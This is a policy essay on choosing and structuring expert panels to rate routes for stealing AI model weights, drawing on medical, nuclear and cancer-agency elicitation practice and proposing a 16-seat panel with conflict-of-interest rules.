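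The medical pattern fits ratings of *defenses* better. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked their experts how effective various countermeasures would be, and an expert who has spent years building shielded rooms is in a similar position to a surgeon rating surgery. The intelligence experts supported such rooms and some cybersecurity experts doubted them, much as vascular surgeons and other doctors disagreed about surgery. In both cases, the supporters may be biased, or they may know something that the doubters don't.

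Hutchings and Raine also found that people whose work was subject to performance criteria were more critical of those criteria than others were. AI company staff are in this position when they comment on security levels that their employers might have to meet. Given this medical research, the organizer might expect developers to object to strict levels, but still has to find out whether their objections are correct. The finding is weaker evidence of how the same staff would rate an attack.

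Differences between professions could well be larger in security than in medicine. The surgeons and other doctors on RAND's panel had all been to medical school, and panelists using RAND's method read a common summary of the research. A chip engineer and a former spy may have no training in common, and there is hardly any research on attempted bribery of AI researchers. So the modest shift in the aneurysm ratings is a poor guide to how much a theft panel's scores might move.

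The biggest difference is that nobody can run a trial. Authorized testers can check some of the ordinary digital routes, at least for the weaker attackers, but they can't stage a hundred operations by a foreign state against average technology companies and count how many succeed. If one panel rates bribery by such a state a 2 and another rates it a 4, there may never be a result that shows which was closer.

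Waiting for real thefts is unlikely to settle it either. The carotid panel's ratings were still worth checking after 14 years because the operation and the arteries had changed little. Attack ratings go out of date much faster, so a rating might already be obsolete by the time a theft that could have tested it became public.

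## Assembling a panel: tests of expertise, roles and conflict-of-interest rules

The organizer has to choose the panel without knowing the correct ratings, because real thefts are unlikely to reveal them in time. The first step is to decide who should rate which attack routes.

### One panel or several

An organizer could ask one mixed panel to rate every attack route, or set up subpanels for digital, physical, supply-chain and human routes. RAND's 38 routes cover such different subjects that hardly anyone knows them all, so members of a mixed panel would have to guess at some ratings. On a subpanel for human routes, people who had recruited agents or investigated bribes would rate bribery.

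Specialists may inflate the ratings for their own subject, as surgeons may do with surgery, and a subpanel drawn from one profession has nobody from another to object. Subpanels may also interpret the rating scale differently. If the physical subpanel gives a 3 to a risk that the digital subpanel would call a 2, a company that compares their ratings will spend money in the wrong place.

Whether adding non-specialists makes a panel more accurate depends partly on whether they all make the same mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four specialists rate a route. They overrate it by half a point on average, and each is typically off by another 0.7 points in either direction, so their average is typically off by about 0.6 points. Then 12 non-specialists join, who have no bias but are typically off by 1.5 points each. If their errors are unrelated, the typical error of the 16-person average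 is about 0.4 points. If the non-specialists' errors correlate at 0.3, perhaps because they have all read the same news stories, it is about 0.7 points, and the specialists would do better alone.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (2024) describes a project that used one mixed panel. Six experts estimated the chances of a type of reactor accident, which required knowledge of leaking valves, bursting pipes and several other specialties. They could skip any question they felt unqualified to answer but rarely did. At the end, they rated their own expertise in each area from 1 to 5. Neither the project team nor its reviewers thought this approach worked very well, and the project's report named it as a possible source of bias. The NRC advises organizers to find people who are comfortable with all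 the technical areas, or else to narrow the problem. Few people are comfortable judging both a bribe and a tampered chip, so this advice suggests using subpanels for stolen weights.

A compromise is to have specialists brief a mixed group, which then does the rating. For example, a former recruiter of agents could explain how often people accept an offer and how often they report it, and answer questions. The non-specialists would have to guess less, and no profession would control the ratings for its own subject.

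One persuasive specialist could inflate everyone's ratings. To reduce that risk, the organizer can have two people with different experience brief the group on each route, such as the recruiter and an investigator of insider cases. The organizer can also collect private ratings before and after the briefing to see how much the briefing changed them. Briefers should describe cases and leave the scoring to the raters. If a recruiter says that three of twelve people accepted, the raters can consider whether AI researchers would behave similarly, but they can do little with "I'd call it a 4" except copy the number or ignore it.

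### Credentials and accuracy

Organizers usually look for experience, seniority and a good reputation. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested whether these predict accuracy. They held six workshops in Australia and New Zealand for 123 people in fields such as medicine, biosecurity and ecology, ranging from near-novices to people with decades of experience. After brief introductions, participants privately rated from 0 to 10 how well they expected themselves and one another to do. They then answered five to ten factual questions about their field, discussed their answers and answered again.

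In workshops studied by Burgman and colleagues, participants agreed closely about who the best experts were. The scores they gave themselves correlated with those their peers gave them at between 0.68 and 0.94, even in workshops where most participants were strangers who had introduced themselves for about a minute. People with more years of experience also got higher scores from their peers. But the scores were a poor guide to accuracy. None of the 12 correlations between scores and accuracy, measured before and after discussion in each workshop, was statistically significant.

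Each workshop had only 13 to 25 people, so a modest relationship between status and accuracy could easily have gone undetected. In nine of the 12 comparisons, people with higher status tended to be more accurate, and the average correlation was about 0.2. Even if that correlation is real, status would account for only about 4 percent of the variance in accuracy.

The group's average answer was usually at least as accurate as that of its most highly regarded member. This comparison favors the group, because Burgman and colleagues used the group's answers from after the discussion and that member's from before it. Discussion improved average accuracy in all six workshops.

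Evidence from cybersecurity is similar. In *Indicators of expert judgement and their significance*, Holm, Ekstedt and colleagues (2013) used four surveys with 271 participants to look for signs of good calibration, meaning that a person's estimates match what happens. Neither experience nor self-rated expertise correlated significantly with calibration. Agreement with other experts correlated with it at 0.41 on average, which would account for about a sixth of the differences in calibration.

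An organizer still shouldn't choose people because they agree with the majority. In the earlier exercise with red and blue teams, the researchers could check only one scenario, and every respondent's estimate for it was above the observed success rate, so agreeing with the group didn't protect anyone from error. A former recruiter may also disagree with everyone else because nobody else has tried to recruit an agent. The organizer should ask people who disagree to explain their views rather than exclude them for disagreeing.

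*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (2018) reports on 76 people who answered questions about the Great Barrier Reef. Their performance did not clearly differ by age, title, type of employer or whether they were recruited through advertisements, conferences, recommendations or professional networks. This suggests an organizer may lose little by looking beyond the usual contacts, although only seven of the 76 came through an advertisement.

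Some evidence suggested that people who had published at least one paper or technical report were better calibrated than those who had not. But requiring publications would exclude many operators and intelligence officers from a theft panel, because their best work is secret.

These studies measured general experience and reputation, not whether someone had personally dealt with the exact thing in question. It is still sensible to ask candidates whether they have carried out a particular kind of attack, investigated one or only read about it. Their answers would at least show whether a rating rests on cases the other panelists haven't seen.

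### Testing the experts

Burgman and colleagues concluded that the only way to identify the most accurate people is to test them. The organizer asks the experts questions that only the organizer knows the answers to. Each expert gives a best guess and a range, and the organizer checks how close the guesses are and how often the ranges contain the true answer. The organizer can then give experts who do well more influence on the final result.

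An organizer could take questions about digital attacks from a testing company's unpublished records, such as how many of its last 50 clients' networks the company entered within a week. Companies that test locks and guards have similar records. But the best records on bribery by foreign states belong to intelligence services, which are unlikely to share them. The public cases are few and often famous, so questions about them would mostly test memory.

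A short test also misjudges many people. Suppose each expert answers ten questions with ranges that should contain the truth 80 percent of the time, and passes if at least seven ranges contain it. The test would fail about 12 percent of well-calibrated experts and pass about 17 percent of overconfident experts whose ranges contain the truth only half the time.

An organizer could use a test on digital attacks to weight experts' ratings for digital routes only. Applying the results to every route would assume that people who judge phishing well also judge spying well. It would also give the most influence to professions whose fields happen to have good test questions.

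Experts may be more willing to take such tests than organizers fear. Only one of the 124 people at the workshops run by Burgman and colleagues refused to share any estimates. Former senior officials might be more reluctant, especially if the organizer planned to publish their results.

### Separating informing from rating

Earthquake researchers have a way to use people with strong opinions without letting them decide the result. In 1997, the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) recommended a procedure for estimating how strongly the ground might shake at a site such as a nuclear plant. NRC published the recommendations and last updated them in 2018. NRC acknowledges that no numerical test can prove that a study has captured the full range of defensible views. Confidence in a study therefore has to come from its procedure, and the same is true of a theft panel.

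| Role | Job in an earthquake study | Possible equivalent on a theft panel |
|---|---|---|
| Resource expert | Presents data and their limitations without arguing for a conclusion | A vendor's analyst who reports how many customers had passwords stolen |
| Proponent | Argues for a model and defends it, but has no say in how much it counts | A hardware engineer who argues that chip tampering deserves a 4 |
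| Evaluator | Questions the others, decides how much each view should count and gives written reasons | A rater |
| Peer reviewer | Checks whether the evaluators justified their decisions, without having to agree with them | An outsider who follows the project from the start |

Evaluators must be willing to criticize even models they developed. The lead evaluator must remove anyone who is repeatedly partial and can't or won't change. Evaluators may reject a view, but they must record why, and they should not give an indefensible view a low weight just to include everyone.

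NRC doesn't automatically disqualify people with a conflict of interest, but recommends documenting it. It also prefers that no single organization dominate the evaluators. RAND's 2024 study didn't meet this preference, because five of the six authors who weighed the experts' remarks worked for RAND. Including an author from Pattern Labs made the group a little more varied, but also introduced a commercial interest.

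In an earthquake study, an evaluator may argue for a model at an announced point and then return to being impartial. NRC reports that this has been useful, and that some people have recommended against using their own models. In its later general guidance, NRC is more skeptical and warns that switching roles completely is psychologically and socially difficult. NRC also uses "proponent expert" in that guidance for someone who makes the judgments, so an organizer who borrows the term should define it.

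Murray and colleagues separated some of these jobs in their ransomware study. Four security experts helped choose the attack scenarios, a single expert with relevant experience reviewed each scenario's starting values, and nine experts estimated how AI would change the values for one scenario. This used scarce experts well, but it gave that scenario's reviewer a lot of influence, because all nine started from values that one person had checked.

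Peer reviewers can help fill gaps in a panel's expertise if they are involved early. In an earthquake study, they examine the proposed list of evaluators at the start and can suggest other experts to hear from. Reviewers who see only the finished report may notice that nobody on the panel has experience planting hidden microphones, but it is then too late to invite someone with that experience.

NRC also considers it very important that evaluators not know the numerical results midway through such a project, because if a plant's owner has already chosen a reactor design, they may be tempted to keep their estimates within the shaking that design can withstand. On a theft panel, someone who sees that an expensive measure is about to move from SL4 to SL3 may be tempted to lower a rating from 2 to 1. Showing experts tentative scores, as RAND did, is a good way to find mistakes, but it would be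 safer to collect everyone's private ratings first.

### Rules for people with an interest

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, assembles scientists to judge what causes cancer. It invites people whose knowledge it needs but who have a conflict of interest as "Invited Specialists". They can inform the scientists but don't take part in judging the evidence. According to the participant list for IARC's *Advisory Group to Recommend an Update to the Preamble* (2018), they can't chair the meeting or a subgroup, or draft text that describes or interprets cancer data.

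Observers have an even smaller role. IARC's published rules require them to declare their interests, allow them to speak only when the chair invites them, and bar them from contributing to the evaluation. The 2018 participant list includes a disclosure that one observer's consulting firm had received money from the American Beverage Association to prepare written and oral comments.

In its general guidance, the NRC advises against using the judgments of people who work for or get substantial support from the companies it licenses, "unless their knowledge is unique in the technical community". That exception could cover many engineers at an AI developer, since few outsiders know how the company stores its weights.

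The US Federal Advisory Committee Act instead requires the membership of committees that advise federal agencies to be "fairly balanced" in the points of view represented and the functions the committee has to perform. This rule doesn't itself exclude people with an interest, and a private organization could voluntarily adopt it for its own panel.

When a panel gives ratings, balancing points of view requires the organizer to guess those ratings beforehand. If the organizer invites five people likely to rate bribery 4 and five likely to rate it 2, the average of 3 results from the choice of panelists. It would be better to balance what panelists know and whom they work for, without asking about their ratings in advance.

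| Rule | What a vendor's analyst or AI developer's engineer could do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquake studies, NRC | Present data, argue for a rating, or rate if able to be impartial | Relies on people to set their interests aside |
| General guidance, NRC | Rate only if their knowledge is unique | The organizer has to decide whose knowledge is unique |
| Invited Specialists, IARC | Brief the raters and answer questions | Raters may misunderstand or ignore the briefing |
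| US advisory committees | Rate alongside people with other views | Somebody has to decide what counts as balance |

Excluding everyone with a commercial interest from rating would have removed the 14 AI company employees from RAND's 2024 panel, and perhaps the six security industry experts, who may have worked for vendors. Without either group, the panel would have had six government specialists, four former AI company staff and two insider-threat experts. The government's share would have risen from less than a fifth to half, and government agencies have interests of their own.

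Losing the developers' staff as raters would matter less for ratings of attacks than for ratings of countermeasures. RAND asked about attacks on an average technology company, while a developer's engineer mainly knows one unusual company. The most useful things the engineer knows are facts, such as how many people can copy the weights, and a briefing can cover those. For countermeasures, however, only someone who works with the models every day may realize that a proposed rule would stop training, or that researchers would find a way around it within a week.

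Vendors' knowledge is harder to pass on because much of their evidence is confidential. If a vendor's analyst only briefs the panel, the raters have to decide how far to trust a summary of data they can't see. If the analyst also rates, the panel's average includes a judgment based on that data, which nobody else can check.

People with a conflict of interest can also influence ratings without giving any themselves. A briefer who describes four dramatic thefts and leaves out forty failed attempts could raise everyone's ratings. The organizer should therefore ask briefers to cover failed attempts as well as successful ones, and should keep a record of what they say. For smaller earthquake studies that consult outside experts, the NRC requires those experts to confirm in writing that the notes of the conversation are accurate.

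A sensible rule for a theft panel would bar people from rating a route if their employer would directly gain or lose from the score. A company that sells email filters could brief the panel on phishing but not rate it. AI developers' staff would not rate any attacks, because their employers might have to pay for all the countermeasures. Everyone else would declare their interests and then rate. The same rule should apply to authors who decide how much each remark counts, since they can have more influence than any single rater.

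### Reporting who said what

Readers can't correct for a panel's makeup unless the organizer publishes more than a list of job titles. A useful report would include:

- the number of people from each profession who received an invitation, accepted and finished
- each profession's ratings for each route, and how many people gave them
- each person's relevant interests, including consulting work
- each score recalculated without each profession in turn.

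NRC already expects organizers to preserve each expert's contribution, explain how they treated unusual views and consider how those views could affect the use of the results. Recalculating the scores is a simple way to do the last of these. Suppose that 14 people, two from each of seven professions, rate eavesdropping by OC3 attackers. (These ratings are invented.)

| Profession | Ratings | Panel's average without this profession |
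|---|---|---|
| Offensive operators | 2 and 2 | 1.58 |
| Defenders | 1 and 1 | 1.75 |
| Intelligence officers | 3 and 3 | 1.42 |
| Insider-threat specialists | 1 and 2 | 1.67 |
| Physical and surveillance specialists | 2 and 2 | 1.58 |
| Hardware and supply-chain specialists | 1 and 1 | 1.75 |
| AI security specialists | 1 and 1 | 1.75 |

The average of all 14 ratings is 1.64, which rounds to 2. It rounds to 1 only if the two intelligence officers are left out, so under RAND's rule their ratings determine whether the countermeasures belong in SL3. They may be wrong, or they may be the only panelists who have seen such an operation succeed. NRC cites a warning that the share of experts who hold a view isn't the probability that the view is correct, so being outnumbered doesn't show that they are wrong. But a reader would know whose reasons to examine, and the organizer of the next panel would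 know to invite more intelligence officers.

### Protecting people in small groups

Reporting ratings by profession can reveal individual experts' answers. The panel that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues assembled in 2025 had only one supply-chain expert, so an average for that specialty would be that person's rating. NRC sees no problem with this because it wants reports to name the experts and document what each contributed. A panel on theft that required this would lose many of the operators and intelligence officers it most needs.

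Publishing only averages can still reveal individual ratings. If 14 ratings average 1.64, and the 13 without the supply-chain expert average 1.54, anyone can work out that the expert gave a 3. In a group of two, outsiders usually can't tell who gave which rating, but each member can work out the other's by subtracting their own from the group's total.

The organizer can combine related professions into groups of at least four, but a group average of exactly 1 still reveals that everyone in the group said 1. A safer option is to publish only whether leaving out a group changes each rounded score, and to let an independent reviewer check the full figures in confidence. The number of people who rated each route is much less sensitive and would show readers which scores rest on only a few opinions.

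### A panel with 16 seats

The following panel is one way to cover RAND's 38 routes. It has fourteen raters and two people who only brief them. All sixteen work for different organizations.

| Seat | Person | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Penetration tester who uses AI tools every day | Knows how much work an ordinary break-in takes now |
| 2 | Former offensive operator for a state | Knows what a large, patient operation can do that a short test can't |
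| 3 | Defender at an ordinary technology company | Knows the kind of target that RAND's ratings assume |
| 4 | Investigator from a government incident-response team | Has seen successful break-ins at many companies |
| 5 | Former recruiter of agents | Remembers refusals as well as acceptances |
| 6 | Former counterintelligence officer from another country | Has seen foreign services' methods and can question seat 5's account |
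| 7 | Investigator of insider cases at companies | Knows what companies do when an employee reports a suspicious offer |
| 8 | Specialist in vetting personnel | Has seen many people with warning signs who did nothing wrong |
| 9 | Tester of locks, guards and alarms | Knows how often people get into buildings without permission |
| 10 | Specialist in finding hidden microphones and leaking signals | Knows how eavesdropping and side-channel equipment performs outside a laboratory |
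| 11 | Hardware security engineer | Can judge whether a tampered device would work |
| 12 | Investigator of compromised suppliers | Knows what buyers check and what they miss |
| 13 | University researcher who studies attacks on AI systems | Knows the AI-specific routes and doesn't work for a developer |
| 14 | Former AI company engineer with no remaining shares | Knows how researchers handle weights, but has no employer who would pay for countermeasures |
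| 15 | Security engineer at an AI developer (briefs only) | Knows how many people and accounts can reach the weights |
| 16 | Threat analyst at a security vendor (briefs only) | Has data from many customers' networks |

Eight of the 14 raters specialize in people, buildings, surveillance, hardware or suppliers, although only 18 of the 38 attack routes fall in those areas. These areas have extra seats because RAND's experts disagreed most about those routes.

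Seats 7 and 8 overlap somewhat, but a single specialist's views may not be typical. In *Judgements about loyalty* (2025), Malmgren and Dahl examined how consistent people's judgments are in Swedish security vetting. Participants considered fewer than half of the foreign connections relevant, contrary to official guidance, and Malmgren and Dahl warn of inconsistent decisions.

In NRC's experience, workshops become less effective when more than six or seven people are making judgments. The 14 raters would therefore discuss the routes in two groups of seven, with each pair of seats (1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on) split between the groups. If the groups reached very different judgments, as happened in the malware workshop, the organizer could at least rule out the absence of a whole profession from one group as the cause.

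The panel wouldn't have time to discuss all 190 combinations of route and attacker class. Panelists could first rate every combination privately. For each route, the groups could then discuss only the weakest attacker class that seems to score above 1, because that class determines the security level. At ten minutes each, the 38 discussions, one per route, would take a little over six hours. Even with briefings, that should fit within three days, NRC's recommended maximum for a workshop session.

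For publication, the organizer could combine the seats into three groups: seats 1 to 4 with 13 and 14, seats 5 to 8, and seats 9 to 12. Each group would then have at least four people.

At the acceptance rates in the two AI hacking studies, filling 16 seats would take between about 29 and 76 invitations, and seats 2, 5 and 6 would probably need the most. If nobody suitable accepts one of those three, the organizer should leave it empty and say so in the report. Giving it to another software engineer would keep the panel at 16 but wouldn't fill the gap in its knowledge.

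Even a full panel misses a lot. It has no criminals, so its view of crime syndicates comes from people who investigate or imitate them. It has no serving spies or state operators, and its former ones may know little about current methods. If these former spies and operators all come from allied countries, they will know rival services only from the outside. One vendor's analyst sees a small part of what attackers do, and one developer's engineer can't speak for other developers. Nobody on the panel has particular knowledge of military takeover, one of RAND's 38 attack routes.

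If there is money for one more rater, the organizer should probably find a second person like the one in seat 10. RAND's experts had especially mixed opinions on side-channel attacks, and few of the other raters are likely to have used the equipment for them.
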